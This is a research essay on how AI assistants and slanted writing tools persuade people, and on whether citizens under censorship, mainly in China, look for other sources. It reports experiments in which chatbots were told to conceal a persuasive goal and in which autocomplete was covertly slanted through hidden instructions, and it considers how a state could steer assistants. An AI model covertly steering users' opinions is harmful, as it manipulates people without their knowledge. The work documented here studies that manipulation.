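Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective than a person because it has no interests. Someone who takes this shortcut doesn't ask who trained the assistant or what they wanted from it.

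The shortcut seems to matter most when the question is about numbers. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people revised their numerical estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. With arguments, people tend to prefer a human source. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, participants trusted an argument more when it was labeled as coming from a human than from an AI. Trust was about the same with the AI label as with no label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with a human expert.

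But people may rate a source poorly and still change their minds. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured opinions before and after people read a message about a policy. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as written by an AI, those labeled as written by a human, and those with no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The same seems to be true of conversations. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human, according to a summary by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

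People don't generally seem to treat political arguments as more objective when a machine makes them, but they don't seem to discount them much either. They apparently respond mainly to the arguments themselves, so propaganda delivered by a machine can still be dangerous.

Telling Americans that a model came from China, a rival country, made little difference to how much it persuaded them in Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026, 403 Americans debated with what they thought was a new model from either an American company, DiscoveryAI, or a Chinese one, ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. Before the conversation, participants had less confidence in the supposedly Chinese model's goodwill and integrity, but just as much in its competence. After three rounds, the two had changed opinions by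 about the same amount, and participants had argued back about equally against each.

This result may not apply to foreign propaganda on topics where the government's interest is obvious. The two topics tested were whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security and whether social media makes people stupid. Neither gave people an obvious reason to think that Beijing wanted a particular answer. People might have been much more resistant to a Chinese model that argued for China's claim to Taiwan.

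### Warnings that do reduce persuasion

People resist an assistant's arguments more when they have reason to think it is working against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards sources that sided with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

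The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%, and the milder one reduced it by 23%. About 34% of participants who saw no warning completely gave up their original belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. People who saw the strong warning also wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the model. Since ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus, the warning left more people with beliefs that experts consider wrong.

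Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's own experiment tested the effect of knowing that the speaker is an AI separately from the effect of knowing its goal. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no notice, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. The label alone made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the chatbot was, but adding the instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect.

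The simplest explanation for the label's failure is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to one, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing a label. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. This rule may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it probably won't protect many people from persuasion by a chatbot they have chosen to use.

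A warning about AI persuasion may not need to reveal the model's specific goal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on a total of 3,208 Americans. One was about housing policy, and the other covered 15 political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Some participants first read a short warning that AI can make mistakes, that people can prompt it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In the second experiment, others also learned which side the model would argue.

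Taken together, the warnings reduced changes of opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The general warning alone reduced them by 46%, and naming the model's goal made no significant difference. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and the general warning's effect in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. The percentage also depends on how one averages the results. On a 100-point scale, conversations without a warning changed opinions by an average of about eight points, and the warnings reduced that change by about two points.

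| What people learned before the conversation | Shift without it | Shift with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would be talking to an AI | 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 | none |
| The model's training data favoured the party they opposed (strong version) | 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 | 0.86 | 28% |
| The chatbot's goal and instructions, with the AI label | 12.6 points out of 100 | 6.3 | about half |
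| AI can be told to persuade and may be one-sided | varied by topic | varied by topic | 46% |

DiGiuseppe and Robison also showed some people a notice that AI has biases in no particular direction, and this reduced persuasion significantly less than their partisan warnings did. The notice added that AI companies try to correct these biases, which may have reassured people. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which succeeded, said that someone might be using the AI to manipulate people. People seem to discount a source more when they suspect a motive than when they only know that it has flaws.

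### An assistant that everyone knows the state regulates

People in China who use Doubao know that it is an AI, and many know that its maker has to follow government rules. This knowledge may have little effect on how far the assistant persuades them if it works like a label, but it could reduce persuasion by a quarter to a half if it works like a warning. The effect probably depends on the assistant's answer. A stock phrase about national unity, or an answer that disappears halfway through, would remind people that the government has an interest in the subject, while a fluent explanation with dates and figures might not.

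Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that vaguely knowing a chatbot has a sponsor isn't enough to make people discount what it says. They told all participants, including those who saw no label, that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot still moved opinion by nearly 13 points in the groups that didn't see its instructions. The commentators in Beijing lost their influence when people saw them as part of a propaganda campaign, but people might find it easier to imagine a commentator following orders than a program that had just helped them with a routine task.

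None of the warnings eliminated persuasion, and a state assistant could make up for some of the lost effect through repetition. If suspicion halved the effect of every conversation in the earlier monthly example, the shift would level off at about 8.3 points instead of 16.7.

It isn't clear whether suspicion would grow or fade over the years. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think people could get used to a disclosure and stop paying attention to it. But people who grew up with official newspapers are practiced at inferring what the papers left unsaid, and may need no reminder to be suspicious. Suspicion doesn't help against omission, since people can't doubt a claim that the assistant never makes.

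### Politics, and everything else

People might distrust a state assistant on politics but trust it on other subjects. A man who expects a one-sided answer about the ruling party may not expect one about his blood pressure, because he sees no reason for the government to lie about it. If the advice works, he has evidence that the assistant is reliable. He may then believe what it tells him about a famine in the 1950s, which he thinks of as history rather than politics and can't check.

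A government could use this trust by putting its doctrine into answers that don't look political. An assistant might overstate the evidence for a traditional medicine that the state promotes, or blame a factory closure on foreign sanctions when the cause was a bad investment by a state bank. This would probably work less well for economics than for history, because people can check more economic claims themselves.

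The experiments offer some indirect support for this kind of selective trust. Orchinik and Rand's warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning reduced it only slightly. The Americans who doubted the goodwill of a Chinese model still thought it was competent. People seem able to suspect an assistant's motives in one conversation without giving up on it for other purposes. But none of the participants then had to rely on the same assistant for information about health or history, so nobody has measured whether their suspicion would carry over.

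People can discount an assistant's answer even when the subject is economics. All six of DiGiuseppe and Robison's topics were economic, and the partisan warnings still led people to discount the answers. People may do the same with any subject they connect with a political side. A government that put too much doctrine into medical advice could teach people to distrust medical answers as well.

### What the evidence from China can show

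The chatbot experiments described here that used bias cues or warnings all took place in Britain or the United States. We found no experiment that tests whether people in an authoritarian country discount political claims from an assistant they know the state regulates. The Chinese experiments on propaganda used news reports, videos and human commentators.

The nearest evidence about assistants comes from *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026), which surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025 about their trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT. People with more trust in institutions felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably compared with ChatGPT's. This advantage was weaker among people with less institutional trust.

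If trust in an assistant follows trust in the state, a state assistant would mostly reassure people who were already loyal and have the most trouble persuading doubters. Nazi radio similarly worked best on listeners who were already anti-Semitic. However, the survey didn't measure persuasion, and all the respondents had recently used both a foreign and a domestic assistant. Most were young, and many were students. People who get around the block on ChatGPT may be unusually aware of what domestic assistants leave out.

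Even an assistant that convinced nobody could help a regime if it discouraged protest, as crude propaganda did in Huang's experiment. A refusal to discuss a strike would remind the user that the government's control extends to private conversations. This might deter people less than a poem on state television does, because they can't see what the assistant tells everyone else. Or it might deter them more, because they have just typed a forbidden question and don't know who will read it.

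## Whether writing assistants move opinions unnoticed

AI can also influence people who haven't asked it anything. Email programs, word processors and phone keyboards suggest the next words as someone types, and the writer accepts them by pressing a key. Suppose a teacher writing to parents about a new history textbook types "The new textbook" and pauses, and the tool suggests "gives pupils a more balanced account of the strikes". She had meant to write that the book leaves a lot out, but the suggestion reads well and isn't exactly wrong, so she keeps it and adds an example of her own. If a colleague asks about the book that afternoon, she may speak of it more warmly than she would have that morning.

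Latent persuasion is a change of opinion caused by a tool's suggestions when the user doesn't notice being persuaded. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Ordinary persuasion requires someone to compose a message for an audience, but a writing tool can shift opinions just by making some views easier to express than others, and its makers may not know it has a slant.

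### A post about social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused typing. Half of them got suggestions that social media is good, and the rest got suggestions that it is bad. The researchers created the slant by placing a hidden instruction before the participant's text. With that instruction alone, the model produced text that agreed with participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

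People who wrote with a slanted tool were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the view it was slanted towards. In a later survey, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the tool slanted in favour of social media. The average answer moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable tool and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects.

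Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the tool. The fastest writers followed its suggestions most closely, possibly because they were being paid and wanted to finish sooner. But the tool also affected what people wrote when they spent four to six minutes on their post, about half as much as it did among the fastest.

Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose views matched it, only 10% said that the tool's suggestions weren't reasonable and balanced. Among those whose views opposed it, 30% said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced.

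The researchers didn't ask people for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made people stick to it. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, and the tool had slightly shifted those answers too. The comparison between groups is still valid because people were randomly assigned. But someone who misremembers their earlier opinion is less likely to notice that it has changed.

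### Five more topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four others followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). It reports two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards, the people who had received suggestions were more in favour of testing than the unaided writers, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is roughly 12 points out of 100, similar to the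 strongest effects of political conversations with a model, although the topics and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with suggestions.

The other experiment dealt with the main weakness of the 2023 study by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each wrote about one of four topics. GPT-4's suggestions opposed the death penalty and letting people convicted of serious crimes vote, and favoured genetically modified crops and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with GPT-4 moved towards these positions, while those of unaided writers didn't change significantly. According to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), even people who started with extreme views moved significantly.

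About three-quarters of the people who wrote with the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced them.

Folhapress reports that about 31% of the tool's users in the first experiment and 35% in the second rejected its suggestions. Yet even people who accepted nothing ended up closer to the tool's side than people who wrote unaided. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the tool accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing probably included many opponents. That would be expected to leave the group further from the tool's side than the unaided writers.

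### Why writing can change the writer

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't considered. The other explanations involve self-persuasion, in which people are moved by what they write or think. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three versions. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, so they adjust the belief. In self-perception, people who aren't sure what they think infer it from what they have just written. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, so people think of those first when they answer the survey.

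| Explanation | People who accept no suggestions should | People who only read a list should |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | change their minds | change just as much |
| Dissonance or self-perception | change only if their own sentences changed | change less |
| Biased scanning | change if the suggestions redirected their thoughts | change less, if the list held their attention less |

The results fit biased scanning best, but they don't rule out the other explanations. People may have skimmed the list, whereas a suggestion appears where the writer is looking, so the difference between the list and the tool could come from attention as much as from the act of writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

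To study what people do while they write, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after a session with a slanted tool, using a replay to prompt their memory. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers tended to stop asking themselves what they thought and instead ask whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the tool. A third disliked the tool's suggestions but, by arguing against them, still wrote about the subject it raised.

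The interviewees felt in control because they could delete or edit anything, but they had no control over which ideas the tool showed them. Two came to trust it enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

In the 2023 sessions, people took about 31% of their text from the tool but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. People who saw at least one suggestion on a subject had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this association could run the other way, since a model continues what someone has begun, so a person writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But that can't explain why people randomly assigned the critical tool wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those assigned the favourable one wrote more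 about connections around the world. So someone who accepts no suggestions may still write, and think, about what the tool brought up.

### Why the warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the tool's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Some warnings did reduce persuasion in conversations with chatbots, by a quarter to a half.

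The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference. According to Science News, the researchers tested a disclaimer similar to the one that says ChatGPT can make mistakes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, vague notices also had less effect than partisan ones. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

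The task probably matters too. A chatbot that argues for a policy gives a suspicious person something to argue with, and people who had read the strongest partisan warning did argue more. Someone using a writing tool is trying to finish a sentence, and mostly checks whether the suggestion is acceptable. A warning prompts them to look for false statements, but every suggestion can be defensible when the slant lies in what the tool never suggests. Once they have added their own examples, the argument is also partly theirs, and learning that the tool was biased gives them no obvious reason to doubt those examples. This may be why telling them afterwards didn't help.

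The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect from the warnings. Suppose its 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups: no tool, the tool alone, a warning beforehand and a warning afterwards. If the tool alone moved opinion by half a point, and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, a warning that cut the shift by 28% would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time. Williams-Ceci said the warnings made no "dent" at all, which suggests the measured differences were small. Still, nobody has tested the same warning on a writing tool and a chatbot in one experiment.

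Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better beside each suggestion. Bhat and colleagues propose using a sidebar for suggestions that might change a writer's argument, and offering several at once. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. A government that wanted the suggestions to change opinions could leave out the warnings and the design changes, but it couldn't easily stop people from writing down their own thoughts first.

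### Short essays and strong slants

All three experiments measured opinions soon after the writing. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether repeated use would add to it. Jakesch and colleagues thought it was probably temporary in their participants. The effects of the political conversations described earlier generally shrank by around half or more within about a month. There is no particular reason to expect the effect of a few paragraphs of assisted writing to last longer, except that people may remember their own arguments longer than someone else's.

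The participants were paid volunteers from an online research site. They wrote briefly about public issues that most of them had probably heard argued before, and they risked nothing by giving an opinion. The tools were strongly slanted; in 2023, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. A commercial tool would usually have a weaker slant, but people might use it every day for years.

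A writing assistant's suggestions don't always change what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, describes earlier findings as mixed on whether a tool's bias reaches the user's text. In one study it cites, by Baumler and Daumé, people wrote stories with a tool that suggested single words that contradicted stereotypes, and the stories remained stereotypical. Single words may be too weak to change the direction of a story, or the stereotypes may have been too familiar. People could similarly resist an official doctrine that contradicted what they had long taken for granted.

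A writing assistant can also change what a text says without changing the writer's opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays people wrote in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning. In a separate study of people writing with a model, extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question.

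A writing assistant's edits matter because other people read the edited text. OII's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes tests in which models from several companies rewrote social media posts. Even when told to preserve the meaning, the models shifted posts towards gun control and feminism, for example, and away from atheism and the death penalty. In simulations based on networks from X and Facebook, these small changes added up and gradually moved opinion across the network. The tests measured the models' edits directly, but the spread of opinion has so far occurred only in simulations.

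### Office software, schools and official letters

None of these studies examined a writing tool that a government had slanted, so the uses below are possibilities rather than findings. Slanting a tool is technically simple. Jakesch and colleagues did it with a short hidden instruction, repeated as people wrote. OII gives an example from an existing product, X's "Explain this post" feature, which relies on Grok. When researchers recreated the feature, Grok's explanations were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line about challenging mainstream narratives. The feature explains posts rather than helping people write them, but an operator could steer a writing tool in the same way.

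A clerk who types that a clinic closed "because of" might see her office software suggest "falling demand" before she has thought about the budget cuts. A doctrine may have more chances to influence people through writing help than through conversation, since Waight and colleagues found that political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese are often for help producing text.

A writing assistant's suggestions in official correspondence would reach both the official and the recipient. For example, the assistant could suggest a sentence about the benefits of redevelopment to an official answering a complaint about a demolished house. The resident would read it, and the official might come to believe it after writing two hundred such letters. Officials are among the people a regime most needs to convince, and their employer can choose their software. But many officials already write in stock phrases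 without believing them, and an assistant that supplied the phrases would give them even less reason to think about the content.

The same doubt applies to schools, because a student who hands in a loyal history essay knows she is writing for a mark, whereas participants in the experiments believed they were giving their own opinions. In the classic version of dissonance theory, people who feel forced to write something don't need to change their minds, because the pressure explains why they wrote it. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories and reported in 2024 that writing against one's own opinion did shift attitudes, but that having a choice made no significant difference. If that holds for political doctrine, even compulsory essays could persuade some of the students who write them. A tool that suggested a sentence at a time might then persuade a student more than one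 that wrote the whole essay, since she would have to supply the connections and examples herself.

A state would probably influence opinion most effectively through unremarkable suggestions on subjects where people have no firm views. Familiar slogans would reveal the source, and in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool were three times as likely to notice its slant as people who agreed with it. A state's writing assistant could also mislead the government. If it changed "the factory is poisoning the river" to "residents have raised questions about water quality", and officials at every level used it, the government might not learn how angry people were until they protested.

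## Whether citizens under censorship look for other sources

A slanted assistant matters much less if people also read other sources. People in China can usually get around the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, by using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer abroad. Yet surveys found that only 3–5% of urban residents used one, according to the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

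### What students did with a free VPN

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would read foreign news if access were free. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 students from two universities in Beijing, most of them from one of the most elite in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to bypass the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a fast, reliable VPN free for 18 months. It took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month.

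Of the students who received only the VPN, 55% activated it. Of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service, 86% activated it within a week. Students who used the VPN regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5% of them regularly visited a foreign news site, and that share didn't change over time.

Other students received four months of encouragement along with the VPN. For the first two months, newsletters told them about blocked sites and how the news there differed from domestic coverage. The newsletters had almost no effect. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. They began reading the paper and continued after the payments stopped. The encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes of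 reading time a week, counting students who never activated the VPN. This increase is very small, though even the paper's American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes.

By the end of the experiment, the two groups thought quite differently.

| | VPN only | VPN and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the VPN | 55% | 69% |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | about 7.4 | about 5.8 |
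| Planned to apply to a foreign graduate school | 21% | about 35% |

In the last three rows, the first column also covers students without a VPN, whose answers were similar. The encouraged students correctly answered about one more of the seven questions on events that Chinese media had censored, but did no better on events those media had covered. They were willing to pay about a third more for a VPN than before, and about 23% paid to renew their subscription.

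Foreign news didn't always make them better informed. Their forecast of China's 2017 growth was further from the official figure of 6.9% than the other students' forecast, though the official figure may itself be wrong. They were also no more likely to protest, and a government may not be very concerned if its best-informed critics plan to leave the country.

Students who had been more favourable to the government changed more than those who had been critical, though Chen and Yang advise caution about this result because they compared many subgroups. The pattern was the opposite for Nazi radio.

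People who expect entrenchment and people who doubt it can both cite this experiment. If citizens don't look for foreign news, a government can leave gaps in its firewall for businesses and scientists. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student a free VPN raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, by only three percentage points, to about 68%. Adding the encouragement raised it to 98%, which suggests that four months of encouragement costing a few dollars could undo much of what censorship had achieved.

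Informed students, however, provided little of that encouragement themselves. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang suggest that people who have never heard of an event don't know to ask about it, and that those who have heard of it may think it risky to bring up.

The students were unusually well educated, and about a quarter had dropped out of the study by the final survey. Using a VPN may also feel riskier now than it did then, because police have occasionally fined people for it.

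### Inconvenience, distraction and a sudden block

Roberts explains the low demand by arguing that most censorship in China works through inconvenience and distraction instead of punishment, which ordinary readers rarely face, though journalists and activists are threatened. She calls the inconvenience "friction" and compares it to a tax. People can reach the information, but doing so takes time or money, so most read something else. Distraction, or "flooding", gives them more of other things to read. She and her colleagues estimate that government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names, mostly to change the subject or cheer for the government.

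Many people don't notice friction. In a survey of urban residents that Roberts describes, only about half of internet users knew that the firewall existed. Among those who knew it was possible to get round it but hadn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble, and few mentioned fear.

Censorship that people notice can backfire. In one experiment in Roberts's book *Censored*, people trying to read an article saw a notice that it was blocked. They were more likely than others to keep looking for information on the subject, and less likely afterwards to support internet regulation. Roberts also compared similar social media users who had written similar posts. Those whose posts censors had removed were more likely to write about the subject again. But visible censorship often frightens people too, as she told Henry Farrell for *China is weaponizing online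 distraction*, so a government has to weigh the fear it creates against the backlash.

The Chinese government caused a much larger reaction on 29 September 2014, when it suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs found that about half of Instagram's users in mainland China stopped posting, while the other half got round the block. In a single day, one VPN rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Users of one Chinese forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

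Most of these people wanted to see photographs rather than political content, but once they had a VPN, they could open everything else the firewall blocked. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter that day, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages about the Tiananmen crackdown, which long-standing VPN users would probably have read already. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, three times as many of the Twitter users discussing his death had joined in the week after the block as Hobbs and Roberts would have expected. But because about six times as many people had joined, each was only about half as likely as a typical new user to discuss it.

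This seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which students had the same entertainment available and hardly any went on to read the news. Scale could explain most of the difference. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimated that 8 to 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram. If 1% of ten million people started reading about politics, there would be 100,000 new readers, but 1% of the 313 students who received only a VPN would be about three.

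The government made VPNs harder to use within a few months, perhaps in response. But it can't prevent every event that prompts people to look for other sources. Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and colleagues found that the pandemic also led people to get round the firewall and read about sensitive subjects (*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, 2022).

### One answer instead of a list of links

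Yang told the American Economic Association that to counter censorship, "We need to tell people where to look." Many people in China now ask AI assistants where to find information, and the government regulates those assistants.

Even a censored search engine sometimes shows people things they weren't looking for. A mother comparing brands of baby milk might see a headline about a contamination scandal, and a blog that censors haven't yet reached might explain who covered it up. If she asks an assistant instead and it only recommends a brand, she sees neither. But an assistant could also mention the scandal, and Kimi K2 has used articles that censors had deleted elsewhere.

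Over time, a drop in chance discoveries could greatly reduce the number of people who read outside sources. Suppose 5% of people a year come across something that makes them look further, and a quarter of them keep looking, which is close to the share of encouraged students who paid to renew. If nobody who keeps looking ever stops, about 22% of the population would be reading outside sources after twenty years. If assistants reduced the chance discoveries to 1% a year, the share would be about 5%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how an assistant could protect a doctrine without persuading anyone of it.

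A refusal could have the opposite effect, because it is as visible as a page announcing a block. If the granddaughter in the earlier example had asked her assistant about the shooting and it had changed the subject, she might have gone back to her grandfather with more questions. DeepSeek's frequent refusals give curious users many such hints, but users will get fewer as Chinese models move from refusals to approved answers. The official limit on refusals may therefore help the government keep people from looking elsewhere, whatever its purpose.

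Assistants can also make foreign sources easier to reach and read. *Censored* lists reading instructions in a foreign language as one of the difficulties of getting round the firewall, and an uncensored model could translate the instructions and then the foreign newspapers. But a person would have to get that model first, and a domestic assistant is unlikely to help.

The Instagram case also suggests that blocking a foreign assistant works better before people come to depend on it. China blocked ChatGPT early, so most people there never formed a habit of using it. Other governments may find this harder because their citizens already use foreign assistants.

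### Who uses foreign assistants, and why others don't

DeepSeek had an estimated 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in the second half of 2025, according to Euronews (2026), citing a report by Microsoft (2026). Its share in Iran and Syria was 23–25%, according to Ground News' *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. American services are restricted in several of these countries, and DeepSeek is free and often the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones, according to ClickOrlando's article of the same title (2026). Its market share therefore doesn't show that people there were trying to escape censorship.

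Still, someone who uses a foreign assistant for convenience can come across an outside view of their own government. In Samokhodskyi's small audit, DeepSeek's answers in Russian echoed the Kremlin much less often than Alice's did. A Russian who got DeepSeek with a new phone might therefore learn something about the killings in Bucha, though probably not about the Tiananmen massacre. If the Russian government suddenly blocked DeepSeek, some users might look for a VPN, as some Instagram users did when it was blocked.

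Microsoft's estimates are rough. They are based on data from its own products, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*. They put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%, yet Doubao already had more users than DeepSeek in August 2025, according to QuestMobile data in Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*. The estimates may also miss people trying to avoid censorship, since a VPN makes its user appear to be in another country. They also don't count people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and the number of people who do this in China, Russia and Iran is unknown.

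In China, more than 90% of users name a domestic model as their first choice. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports interviews in early 2025 with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese assistants. Many wanted their data to stay in China. One office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data, she could at least seek legal protection, but she wouldn't know whom to call in the United States. A teacher said that choosing Doubao felt like "supporting our own team".

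Several of them also used ChatGPT for some purposes. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her data from the American government, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on the Chinese government's shortcomings because he had noticed that Chinese assistants gave "template-like" replies that named no real flaws. An approved answer can therefore also make people suspicious if it is bland enough. Twenty people in China's most international city can't tell us how common this is, but they do show that some people who turn to a domestic assistant first also use other sources.

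### Satisfaction, fear, cost or not knowing what is missing

How long low demand for other sources could protect a doctrine depends on why demand is low. If people were satisfied with what they had, the doctrine might survive even without a firewall, at least until something went badly wrong. Chen and Yang mention research showing that East Germans who could watch Western television became more supportive of their regime. The students in their own study don't fit this explanation well. At the start, about 69% declined to say that they completely trusted the central government, and students who read some foreign news wanted more. Pride in domestic assistants may be a better example of satisfaction, but someone can be proud of Doubao and still doubt its answers about politics.

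Fear would make the doctrine less secure than it looked, because people who had only pretended to believe it could abandon it quickly once the danger passed. Fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in the experiment, where $2.50 was enough to get students reading. The students also didn't seem to be hiding distrust of the government, since a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure, 69.7%. Most used the VPN to watch pornography at least once, even though they had agreed to let the researchers log their activity. But these were students in 2015–2017, and someone who types a question into a registered app today may worry more about who will read it. That worry can also push people towards foreign assistants, as the graduate student's choice of ChatGPT shows.

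A free VPN made little difference to the students' news reading, so money can't have been their main reason for not reading outside news. Small inconveniences may matter more to people with less education or technical skill. If expense or inconvenience were the main obstacle, a doctrine would last only as long as the government could keep outside information hard to reach. Each cheaper VPN or good translation tool would weaken the doctrine, and the government would have to respond.

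The experiment's results fit best with students having underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, even though more than 99% of them knew about internet censorship. Those who read foreign news came to value it more, while merely hearing about it had almost no effect. Chen and Yang can't rule out that the students who read it also formed a habit.

A doctrine that is protected because people don't look for other sources could go unchallenged for generations, then lose support within months once they had a reason to look. AI assistants could make such reasons rarer by answering every ordinary question well enough that nobody needs another source, which could entrench the doctrine for a long time. To lock it in, though, the government would also have to prevent the epidemics, accidents and unpopular bans that have sent people looking before, or make sure that people found nothing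 when they looked.
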